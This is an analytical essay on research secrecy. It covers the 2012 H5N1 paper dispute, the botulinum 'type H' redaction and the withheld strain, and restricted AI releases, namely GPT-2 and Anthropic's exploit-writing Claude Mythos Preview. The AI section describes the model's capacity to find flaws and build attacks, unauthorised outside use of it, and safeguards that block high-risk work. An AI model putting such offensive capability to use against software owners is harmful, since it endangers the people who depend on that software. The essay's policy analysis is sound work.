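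Officials gave the members diplomatic reasons to publish as well as legal ones. In 2011, after years of negotiation, countries had agreed to share flu samples and information through the WHO. Governments of countries where H5N1 was killing poultry, such as Indonesia, saw redaction as an American decision to keep health information from them. Secrecy could have lost their cooperation and made a natural pandemic harder to detect.

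Members learned about some of these drawbacks in the classified briefing. Keim said the intelligence officials were confident that publication would add little risk and that withholding the papers would do political damage. The members had to take this "on faith", since the supporting evidence was classified above the level of the briefing. Keim thought the briefing greatly affected their votes. The secret label may have added to that effect, as it did in the experiments on foreign policy papers, although here it would have pushed the group towards openness.

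The molecular biologist Richard Ebright, who thought NIH should never have funded the research, gave a more practical reason. He told Butler and Ledford that much of the information was already public and that somebody would probably leak the rest. If he was right, redaction would have kept the details secret only briefly, and full suppression not much longer.

### Osterholm's letter

On 12 April Osterholm wrote to Amy Patterson, the NIH official who oversaw the board, that the meeting's agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He thought officials had looked for a way out of an awkward situation instead of weighing the risks and benefits, though he did not accuse anyone of a sinister motive. Two CIDRAP articles cover the dispute. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarises the letter, which leaked the next day, and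 *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) summarises Patterson's reply. Osterholm directs the centre that publishes CIDRAP, but both articles disclose this and report the two sides in detail.

| Osterholm's complaint | Patterson's reply |
|---|---|
| The agenda and speakers favoured publication | NIH sent members a draft agenda on 21 March, and Osterholm did not comment |
| NIH did not invite experts he had suggested | NIH had no record of any suggestions from him |
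| No disinterested expert assessed how easily others could repeat the work | The members were experts themselves and discussed this at length |
| Nobody from frontline surveillance spoke | An Agriculture Department official and a senior WHO official represented this field |
| The security briefing was "useless" and ignored careless or rogue scientists | Several agencies took part and answered questions, and many members found it thorough |
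| The board had only postponed the problem | Its task was to judge two manuscripts, and work on wider policy was under way |

In a letter quoted in 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012), Patterson also denied that there had been a "right answer". She said NIH had asked the board to judge revised papers, not to reconsider its earlier advice. Sandman thought most outsiders would find this distinction disingenuous.

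Keim largely agreed with Osterholm about the choice of speakers. He told the Senate that the main speakers were the two authors, who wanted to publish in prestigious journals, and a third scientist who worked with both teams. He did not think this mattered, because scientists are used to questioning one another's data and had questioned Fouchier hard. Fauci also trusted the members to resist any bias, and he defended the security briefing.

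Their answer deals with only part of the problem, because asking hard questions does not replace the knowledge of an expert who is absent. When Fouchier and Kawaoka said their findings would help surveillance, a field worker could have told the board whether anyone was able to use them. Osterholm reported that experts at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told him the data would change little without major new resources. Inglesby, who was not on the board, testified that few laboratories sequenced bird viruses in real time and that officials would kill infected flocks whichever mutations they found. Fauci replied that research often takes a long time to become useful. That is a fair defence of basic science but a weaker reason to publish a dangerous method at once.

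Some members also had conflicts of interest, because they were judging NIH-funded papers while depending on NIH for their own grants. Imperiale admitted that the thought of upsetting his funder had crossed his mind, but said he had followed his conscience, which favoured publishing both papers. Fauci called the idea that his institute would retaliate "preposterous". The members had opposed full publication in November despite depending on NIH, which counts against the strongest suspicion, that this dependence dictated their decisions.

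A more balanced meeting might not have changed the result. Four of the twelve members in the majority would have had to switch sides to defeat publication. That could have happened, since Keim said all twelve were uneasy about how little they knew of the virus. But even if better witnesses had persuaded four of them that the benefits were small, those four would still have had to choose between publishing the whole paper and suppressing all of it. Losing the option to redact probably changed the vote more than the choice of speakers or the correction about lethality did. Nobody can test this properly, because Keim and some others never said how they voted, and there seems to be no record of how each member ranked the three options.

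### Publication and the research pause

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 21 June. The Dutch government had looked into using export controls to stop Fouchier's paper. Osterholm's worry about postponing the problem was reasonable, because Fouchier had told the March meeting about a further result not in the manuscript. A later paper could raise the same questions, and the board would still have no way to restrict access to it.

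On 20 January 2012, Fouchier and 38 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments. They extended it while the American and Dutch governments reviewed what laboratory precautions the work needed, and ended it in January 2013. The pause slowed new findings without hiding existing ones, and researchers who had not signed could carry on.

### US policy since 2012

On 29 March 2012, the first day of the board's meeting, the government issued a policy on dual-use research. The policy required federal agencies to review projects they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1. Agencies could change an experiment, ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or withdraw the money. When Fauci's institute checked the 381 grants and contracts it had given to outside scientists, it flagged 10, seven of them on influenza. It flagged none of its own scientists'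 404 projects.

Ebright welcomed the early reviews but called the lack of independent oversight a serious weakness, and Keim made a similar complaint. An agency is poorly placed to decide that it should not have funded a project.

A 2014 policy made universities responsible for reviewing their own work. In October of that year the government paused funding for some experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after issuing new guidance that year on reviewing research with potential pandemic pathogens. A 2024 policy combined this guidance with the 2014 policy on university review.

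President Trump replaced that approach in May 2025 with Executive Order 14292. The order suspended federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function", meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful, and called for a new policy. The United States Government (2026) issued the new policy on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society, for example by helping a pathogen spread or changing which species it infects. Fouchier's study would almost certainly fall under the ban, and Kawaoka's probably would too.

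Borderline projects go to a single review body. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, their names are public, and they include specialists in ethics, law enforcement and public health as well as biology. This meets part of Keim and Osterholm's request. The body also makes it harder for scientists to avoid review by declaring their work harmless, because it may audit up to a quarter of such declarations each year. A scientist or university can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years over a false declaration.

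The rules on publishing finished work are much looser. They list information hazards among the harms reviewers should consider, and they suggest journals might examine risky manuscripts more strictly. But they include no system for giving approved scientists the details of a redacted paper, although the NSABB urged the government in 2012 to create one quickly. If an experiment produced an unexpected and dangerous result, reviewers could again have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

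Critics think the ban is too vague. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology argues that the ban's broad categories could stop work the country needs to respond to outbreaks. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the ban could turn out too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

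The 2025 suspension remains in force until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review body. As of September 2026 it covered 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some antibody studies had also stopped. If these projects are as harmless as critics say, suspending them does similar harm to needless secrecy, except that the findings will not exist at all.

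## The botulinum toxin that was not new, 2013 to 2015

In October 2013 two scientists at the California Department of Public Health, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, reported a new type of botulinum toxin but left out its gene sequence. They believed no existing treatment worked against it. Other laboratories could not check this, because Arnon's laboratory had the only samples and would not share them. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, finally got samples, its scientists found that a treatment already in the national stockpile worked.

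Botulinum toxin, the most poisonous substance known, comes from bacteria and paralyses people by blocking signals from their nerves. By 1970 scientists had found seven types, named A to G. Scientists tell the types apart by testing which antitoxin neutralises them. Antitoxins are antibodies, and doctors also use them as treatment. A toxin that none of the seven antitoxins neutralises therefore counts as a new type, and doctors have no treatment for it. The claims that "type H" was new and that it was unusually dangerous rested on the same experiments.

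### The first tests

Arnon's laboratory diagnoses botulism in babies from stool samples. One baby, who survived, carried a bacterium that made ordinary type B toxin and a smaller amount of a second toxin. To identify the second toxin, Barash and Arnon used the standard test, in which researchers give mice a toxin together with an antitoxin and see whether the mice live. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reports that none of the CDC's seven antitoxins neutralised the strain's toxins. Combinations of antitoxins and a US Army antitoxin that covered all seven types also failed to neutralise the second toxin. Barash and Arnon then used the strain to make their own antitoxin in rabbits. It protected mice against the second toxin but not against ordinary type A or F. By the usual definition, these results made the second toxin an eighth type.

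Two details look more important in hindsight. First, the army antitoxin did work at a high enough dose. *Immunological Characterization and Neutralizing Ability of Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Botulinum Neurotoxin* (Fan, Barash and colleagues, 2016) reports that it failed at potency ratios up to 595:1 and succeeded at 1190:1. A ratio of 595:1 means roughly that the antitoxin was nominally strong enough to neutralize 595 times as much toxin as the mice received. Second, the discoverers noticed that part of the toxin resembled type A. *Molecular characterization of a novel botulinum neurotoxin type H gene* (Dover, Barash and colleagues, 2014), the second of the two original papers, called that part "nonneutralizing".

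### Publishing without the sequence

The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally requires authors to put gene sequences in a public database. Arnon proposed leaving this one out after discussing the idea with federal agencies, which the editors said included the CDC, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the NIH institute for infectious diseases. Scientific American's *Researchers Keep Mum on Botulism Discovery* also lists the army's infectious disease laboratory.

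David Hooper, the journal's deputy editor, said the discovery was important enough to announce without delay. The journal planned to publish the sequence once somebody had developed an antitoxin. Hooper told Scientific American that the editors would have been uncomfortable with this plan without the agencies' opinions. He told NPR that, as the editors understood it, people working on countermeasures would get the withheld information (*Why Scientists Held Back Details on a Unique Botulinum Toxin*, 2013).

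Ron Fouchier, whose bird flu paper had caused trouble a year earlier, asked why the Californians had not waited for an antitoxin and then published everything. He argued that laboratories elsewhere could not use the incomplete papers to recognise the strain. Gilberto Chavez, an official at the California department, replied that even partial information helped with diagnosis and treatment and would speed up work on an antitoxin.

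One of the journal's reviewers had made much the same objection as Fouchier. According to NPR (2014), the reviewer agreed that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky, but thought that without it the paper had little value for medicine or defence. The reviewer advised waiting a year or two, until countermeasures existed. Waiting would have been an improvement only if Arnon had shared the strain in the meantime. If he had kept both the strain and the news to himself, botulism researchers outside the government would not have known there was a strain to ask for.

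Biosecurity specialists mostly approved of withholding the data. In December 2013, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues wrote in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research* that they knew of no earlier life-science paper redacted for security reasons. CIDRAP reported their approval in *Biosecurity experts laud withholding of data on new toxin*. Three of the paper's six co-authors, Keim, Osterholm and Relman, had been on the board that reviewed the bird flu papers. No other laboratory had yet tested the claim that the toxin was new.

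### An approval that nobody had given

The editors told readers that a government committee had reviewed and approved the submission of both manuscripts. Korch (2014) denied this on behalf of the Department of Health and Human Services in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, saying that the government had not seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them and had never recommended withholding the sequence.

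In January 2013 Korch himself had written to Arnon that government representatives thought the discovery should be published, and that the government supported his submitting "any and all manuscripts" about it. An editor could easily have mistaken this for clearance of the whole plan. California's health department had also told reporters that it withheld the sequence at the request of federal agencies, a statement it later retracted. Arnon had already emailed the editors, though only after the papers were out, to say that there had been no such recommendation.

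The national biosecurity board could have examined the plan, but nobody asked it to. Relman told NPR that none of its members had heard of the work until the journal sent it to him. The editors thought they were relying on the agencies' judgement about redaction, but the agencies had never made one.

### The requests for the strain

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The CDC asks for the strain |
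| May 2012 | Officials from several agencies ask for it at a meeting with Arnon |
| September 2012 | An NIH official asks again by email |
| October 2013 | The papers appear, and researchers in Germany and Wisconsin then ask for the strain or its sequence without success |
| January 2014 | The CDC receives the strain |
| December 2014 | Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publish the sequence |
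| June 2015 | CDC and University of Wisconsin researchers publish their tests |

Most of this timetable comes from NPR, which obtained internal emails under California's public records law. The officials at the May 2012 meeting wanted to know whether stockpiled antitoxins, or vaccines then in development, would work against the toxin. Leonard Smith of the army laboratory recalled that everyone from the government seemed to want the strain and that Arnon was "very reluctant to release it". In September Michael Kurilla of NIH wrote that he would "simply declare defeat" on what might be a serious gap in the country's defences if Arnon offered only more letters and unproductive conversations.

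Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked for the sequence several times. He said even part of it would have helped laboratories around the world diagnose patients poisoned by the new toxin. According to Rummel, Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin, apparently meaning that Iranian scientists might use the information for a weapon. Rummel doubted that the sequence alone would pose any threat.

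Arnon told the editors that he feared hackers, and that his team had kept the sequence off its computers' hard drives and deleted emails that might reveal it. He also worried that anyone could request the sequence under the public records law, and he asked the journal for an editorial that would help if a legal dispute arose. Smith, a friend of his, said that Arnon did not want to be accused of releasing something that could harm the United States.

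These fears explain why Arnon kept the sequence out of print, and perhaps why he refused a foreign laboratory, but not why he kept the strain from the CDC and the army for so long. He was not available for an interview with NPR, so his reasons for that are unclear.

### The later tests

Susan Maslanka of the CDC led the new tests, with colleagues there and at the University of Wisconsin. Her team tested the strain's toxins with various combinations of antitoxins, first in mice and then on nerve cells in the laboratory. CIDRAP reports that type A and type B antitoxins together blocked the toxins completely, and that combinations lacking either one failed. Type B antitoxin neutralised the strain's ordinary type B toxin, so type A antitoxin must have neutralised the supposed type H. A licensed product called BAT, which contains antitoxins against all seven types, also worked in mice and cells.

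The gene sequence explained this by showing that the toxin is a natural hybrid of types A and F. In an NPR interview, Robert Tauxe of the CDC compared it to the scissors on a Swiss Army knife. The blade, which cuts a protein in the nerve cell, is like type F, but the handle, which antibodies recognise, is very similar to type A.

The government therefore had a working treatment all along. It had ordered 200,000 doses of BAT for the national stockpile in 2006, according to a presentation on the website of the EMA, the European medicines regulator.

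One outsider, the Wisconsin researcher Johnson, had already suspected a hybrid. In *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H* (2014), he pointed out that combinations of antitoxins A, B and F had given mice some protection in the Californians' own experiments. He knew of earlier hybrids of types C and D that had also resisted the usual antitoxins. Arnon had refused him, and he later joined the team that tested the strain, so that team was not entirely neutral. However, the discoverers have since accepted its main result.

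### Why the results differed

Maslanka suggested that the army antitoxin, an older product the military never licensed, had lost some strength by the time the Californians used it. She called this a guess. Lost strength cannot be the whole explanation, because the CDC's own antitoxins had failed in California too.

The dose was probably more important. In the later tests, according to Fan and colleagues, research antitoxins worked at ratios between 20:1 and 200:1, while BAT needed more than 500:1. That hardly conflicts with the results for the army's version, also a seven-type product, which failed at 595:1 and worked at 1190:1. One team concluded that existing antitoxins did not neutralise the toxin, and the other concluded that large amounts did.

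The large amounts of antitoxin make sense for a hybrid. Only a small part of the hybrid closely resembles type A, so many of the antibodies in a type A antitoxin have nothing to attach to. Two antitoxins that work equally well against ordinary type A could perform very differently against the hybrid, depending on how many of their antibodies bind to the part that resembles type A.

The mouse test may have added to the confusion. *Navigating the Complexities Involving the Identification of Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a review of the field, reports that the test's results vary a great deal. Johnson also warned that when a strain makes a lot of one toxin and little of another, it is extremely hard to tell which one killed the mice. He questioned whether the Californians had checked that their antitoxins were effective. The published papers do not show how much each of these factors mattered, but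 retesting the original batches side by side could.

### How the secrecy blocked the correction

Arnon's team withheld the sequence because it believed that no antitoxin worked. It also kept the strain, which other laboratories needed to test that belief. The journal had agreed to release the sequence once somebody developed an antitoxin. One already existed, but the scientists who could have discovered this were still waiting for samples.

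The claim seemed to gain support when the editors cited it as the reason for breaking their own rule and biosecurity experts praised the decision. None of them had tested the toxin, so their agreement added no evidence that it was dangerous.

Other scientists could not rediscover the toxin independently, the way Fermi and Bothe could each measure their own graphite during the war. The only known source was a strain from one Californian baby, so everyone else depended on Arnon. The correction began when Johnson used mouse results that Arnon and Barash had published to argue that the toxin was a hybrid. It could go no further until the CDC had the strain. Even then, according to Keim, scientists had to work out the sequence again because the Californians had never shared theirs.

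The delay was long compared with the work. The CDC received the strain in January 2014, and by December its preliminary results had helped persuade the FDA scientists that the sequence was safe to publish. If the strain had arrived by the end of 2011 and the work had gone equally fast, the CDC would have had the same results in late 2012, almost a year before the papers came out.

Redaction did much less damage than refusing to share with other laboratories. In a commentary on the new tests, Keim praised the Californians for recognising the risk and the journal for its solution. But he thought that other laboratories should have had the strain sooner, perhaps before publication, and that they could have received the sequence in confidence, for example through a third party. He added that it is unethical to hinder competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons, but CIDRAP does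 not report that he accused Arnon of this.

Lewis and colleagues point out that the secrecy also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. They think the worst realistic outcome was a new terror weapon rather than a global catastrophe, because even states had found such toxins hard to spread. They also think at least limited disclosure was probably justified.

Giving the strain to the CDC would have been right whether or not the toxin was as dangerous as it seemed. The CDC would have found out if existing antitoxins worked, and if they didn't, the government needed as much time as possible to make a new one. Arnon could have seen this without knowing which was true, so criticism of the refusal does not depend on hindsight.

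### The discoverers' side

Barash and Arnon had better grounds for their original claim than the outcome suggests. Every antitoxin they tried had failed at ordinary doses, and their rabbit experiment also pointed to a new type. They raised the security problem without being required to. The journal's sceptical reviewer agreed that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky, and the FDA scientists published it only after learning of evidence that a treatment worked. Withholding the sequence from the public in October 2013 was reasonable given what Barash and Arnon believed at the time, but they should have let others test that belief.

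In a brief defence, California's health department said that it does not usually find agents of possible national security importance and that it had chosen to proceed carefully because there was no immediate threat. The claim that there was no immediate threat is hard to reconcile with Relman's 2013 editorial, in which he wrote that the authors thought the sequence posed "an immediate and unusually serious risk to society". The department may have meant only that nobody else had fallen ill. According to NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2015), the department had by then handed decisions about the strain and sequence to the federal government.

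The discoverers still think the toxin is more unusual than their critics say. In *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* (2019), Fan, Barash and colleagues accept that type A antitoxin neutralises it, but they found that most of the molecule is immunologically unlike any of the seven known types. They would call it type HA. Harvard Medical School's *Uncovering Toxin X* calls type H "a false alarm", and researchers generally still count seven types.

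The dose of antitoxin needed matters more than the toxin's name. Fan and colleagues report that neutralising the hybrid takes about 500 times as much BAT as neutralising ordinary type A toxin. They estimate that one vial would be enough for the toxin levels in one study of food poisoning patients, but not for the highest level on record, so some patients might need a second vial early. The CDC could have begun working out the right dose in 2011 if it had received the strain when it first asked.

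## Two AI models held back: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Arnon had the only samples of his toxin, so for years nobody else could find out whether it was as dangerous as he believed. A company that withholds an AI model is in a similar position, because it holds the only copy and has run most of the tests. In February 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2, a model that wrote text. It had little evidence that the model was dangerous, and it released the whole model within nine months. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, which finds flaws in software and writes attacks that exploit them. Anthropic had much better evidence of danger, but it is still hard to tell how much the restriction helped the people who defend software.

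### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. Given an opening, the model could continue for several paragraphs, and on popular subjects about half of its attempts were reasonable. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce spam and abusive posts. It published a paper and a smaller version, about a twelfth of the size, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew other researchers could build a copy, and hoped the delay would give the field time to discuss what to do.

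In May, OpenAI decided to release larger versions of GPT-2 in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports the credibility scores below, which come from a survey by researchers at Cornell. A model's parameters are its individual weights.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | Share of full size | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | not reported |
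| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

The final version of GPT-2 wrote text that was barely more convincing than the August version's, and OpenAI gave this as one reason for releasing it. By the same reasoning, OpenAI had already taken most of the risk with the August release.

Four research groups studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before the public could, which let them test OpenAI's fears about the model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises their contract, which required them to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it and to get written approval before publishing. OpenAI could refuse approval only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later suggested that a neutral "staged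 release board" should choose who gets early access, partly so that testers need not fear losing it if they share unflattering results.

Meanwhile, other people were building copies. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that by August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he would publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University published theirs in August, partly to show that anyone could. As in the unilateralist's curse, one group was enough to end the restriction. People who were satisfied with a copy had waited about six months. OpenAI had not known how quickly others would catch up, and it mostly could not find out how far along their copies were.

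OpenAI's staff also watched public websites and anonymous forums for signs of misuse. They found some discussion of misuse but no working tools, and the participants seemed to understand little about the technology. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion to media attention after the February announcement, and say it had declined by mid-May. If they are right, the warning was itself a small attention hazard. They acknowledge that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

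Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of the partners, showed that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. Such text was hard to detect. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company thought a deployed system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. High accuracy matters because most text is genuine. Suppose 1% of a million posts are machine-written, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the human ones. It would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so 84% of the flagged posts would be human-written.

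### The argument over GPT-2

As evidence, OpenAI's February announcement offered mainly hand-picked text samples and a list of things people might do with the model. It ended with an invitation to apply for a job. No outside body reviewed the decision to withhold GPT-2. According to Whittlestone and Ovadya, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that the decision was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype.

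Some critics thought defenders needed the model. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that these models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he wrote that such models were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, thought a delay of several months was too long by the standards of software security.

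The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision by arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that AI research could not go on indefinitely without considering how people would misuse its products. A more modest defence is that OpenAI was practising. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that if much more dangerous systems are coming soon, it makes sense to work out how to release them carefully, even if current ones don't need it. More dangerous systems did come, and the practice had little downside because researchers had the smaller versions to work with from the start.

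GPT-2 was probably a mild case of needless secrecy. The best evidence is that a half-size version, whose text was almost as convincing, was public for about three months and OpenAI could find no misuse of it.

### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic said the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It expected others to have similar models soon, and it wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in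 free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked it for an attack in the evening and found a working one the next morning. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack), while the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. However, the test setup lacked some of the real browser's defences, and Firefox's developers had already fixed the flaws.

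In its announcement, Anthropic did not name the people who made the decision. In the system card, the document that accompanies a new model, it attributes the decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". Anthropic's main safety rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a third-party summary, describes a Responsible Scaling Officer who makes determinations after tests and internal feedback. But Anthropic writes in the system card that the restriction "does not stem from" that policy's requirements. Contributors to *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a LessWrong discussion, disagreed about what this meant. One reading is that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release. Another is that the danger was specific to hacking and Anthropic handled it separately. In either case, Anthropic used its own discretion, and a later management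 could have released the same model without breaking the policy.

Anthropic chose partners by how much of the world depended on their software. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. The company estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of its partners could affect over 100 million people. New members also had to meet its security requirements.

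techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* reports that an unsecured store of website content revealed Claude Mythos Preview's existence before the announcement, and that outsiders later used the model without permission. The article argues that calling the model too dangerous to release had made it an obvious target.

### What outsiders could check

Over 99% of the flaws had no patch in April, so Anthropic could not responsibly describe them. Instead, it published cryptographic commitments made with a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to make two different files with the same string.

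Suppose Anthropic writes a report on a browser flaw and publishes only the report's hash. Attackers learn nothing useful from the hash. Once the browser's makers have fixed the flaw, Anthropic publishes the report, and anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the earlier one. A match shows that Anthropic already had that exact report when it published the hash. Anthropic promised to reveal each document within 135 days of telling the software's makers about the flaw.

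Until then a hash proves very little. Carlini and colleagues admit that the files could be empty. Their post contains 15 hashes, which could confirm only a tiny part of a claim about thousands of flaws. Even a revealed report does not prove that the model found the flaw without human help. The method would not have settled the botulinum dispute either, because other scientists questioned what the toxin did, not whether Arnon had its sequence.

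Anthropic later extended the scheme and now keeps a public ledger, which had 7,349 commitments by 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). A company could cheat by committing to many reports and revealing only the good ones, but the ledger still lists withdrawn entries. Its dates are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared there. A sceptic would need an archived copy of the page to check when a hash was published.

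In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that Anthropic had shown only its successes. Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of 198 reports, but the company had not said how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* noted that the 244-page system card contained no count of flaws. One reader of Schneier and Lie's essay dismissed the danger as marketing and cited GPT-2 as the precedent, so OpenAI's practice run with GPT-2 may have eroded some trust.

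The ledger now includes data that partly addresses the complaint about false alarms. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% of them real. However, Anthropic hired the firms, the figures include its other models, and the firms had reviewed only 17% of nearly 38,000 candidates. They reviewed serious flaws first, so the rate for everything the model reports could be different.

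In its separate report on the risk of the model itself misbehaving, Anthropic redacted some passages but let many of its technical staff and some external reviewers see them. It asked the reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. OpenAI did less than this in 2019, although Anthropic still chose who could see the passages.

### Outside tests and the June release

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of the model. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes the model as a step up from earlier ones, with a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Quinn, a journalist, stresses that the institute could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

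Academics soon produced harder tests. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. Mythos Preview took full control of the engine on 21 of them, and no other model did so even once under the same conditions. Anthropic ran its own models, but the benchmark's designers checked the transcripts and a program scored the results.

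*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, concluded that the model's jump in writing exploits was real, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure of a jump in finding flaws, because the rise in reported flaws came with a surge in spending on the search. This helps explain how the security company Aisle could reproduce many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, public models, a result Schneier and Lie mention. Reproducing a published example is easier than making the discovery, since the searcher knows what to look for. But if cheaper models can find many of the same flaws, restricting Mythos Preview kept fewer of them from attackers. Cheng and colleagues say Anthropic worried most about the model's skill at building complete attacks. Its abilities also went beyond ordinary bugs, since Anthropic's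 *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* credits it with an improved attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme.

Sceptics also pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and caused no catastrophe when it came out. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic overestimated the harm, because Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, the skill Anthropic was most worried about.

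On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with those safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners.

Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. It had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, so perhaps it settled for less precise ones that also blocked some legitimate work. Outsiders had no published standard for judging whether the safeguards were ready.

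The US government then used export controls to suspend all access to both models. It later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted security teams and life scientists could apply for the latest unrestricted version, while the public got Fable.

### Whether the head start helped defenders

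By June, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as a comparable scan with an older Claude model had found.

Finding a flaw does not protect anyone until it is fixed. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, which had patched 629 of them (12%). Outside firms had confirmed about 6,000 flaws but passed only 1,862 on to the projects, because checking and reporting take so long. Even a released patch protects only people who install it. It can also help attackers. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn a public description of a fixed flaw into a working attack.

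The benefit of the head start is therefore closer to this:

flaws closed to attackers = flaws patched in time × chance that attackers would have found each × share of users who installed the patch

Assuming 629 patches, an illustrative 10% chance of discovery and half of users updating, the benefit is equivalent to closing about 31 flaws for everyone. That may still be worth a great deal if one of them is in software that runs hospitals. But it is far fewer than the thousands in the announcement, and many of the 629 patches may have come after June.

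Researchers could estimate the chance of discovery by giving later models the old, unpatched software and seeing which flaws they find. They could also look for attacks on flaws that partners had already fixed, since the head start would have limited the damage from those attacks. Comparing the April partners with those that joined in June might reveal a difference in successful attacks, although Anthropic chose the April group because it was unusually important. So far the published figures count flaws and patches, not attacks prevented.

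The length of the head start is uncertain too. If rivals follow Epoch's trend, they would reach the same level in about November 2026. In June, Anthropic expected many of them to have such models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards.

### Who should choose who gets access

Schneier and Lie give Anthropic credit for restraint but object that a private company decided which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. If it misses a flaw in the software that runs a hospital, they write, people who had no say in the decision will suffer the consequences. They also think choosing large vendors had a technical drawback. The model works best on widely used software that resembles its training data, and it needs help from specialists with medical devices, industrial controls or regional banking systems. An attacker with that expertise could supply the help, while most defenders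 in those fields had no access to the model. Schneier and Lie want independent audits, published performance figures and funded access for researchers.

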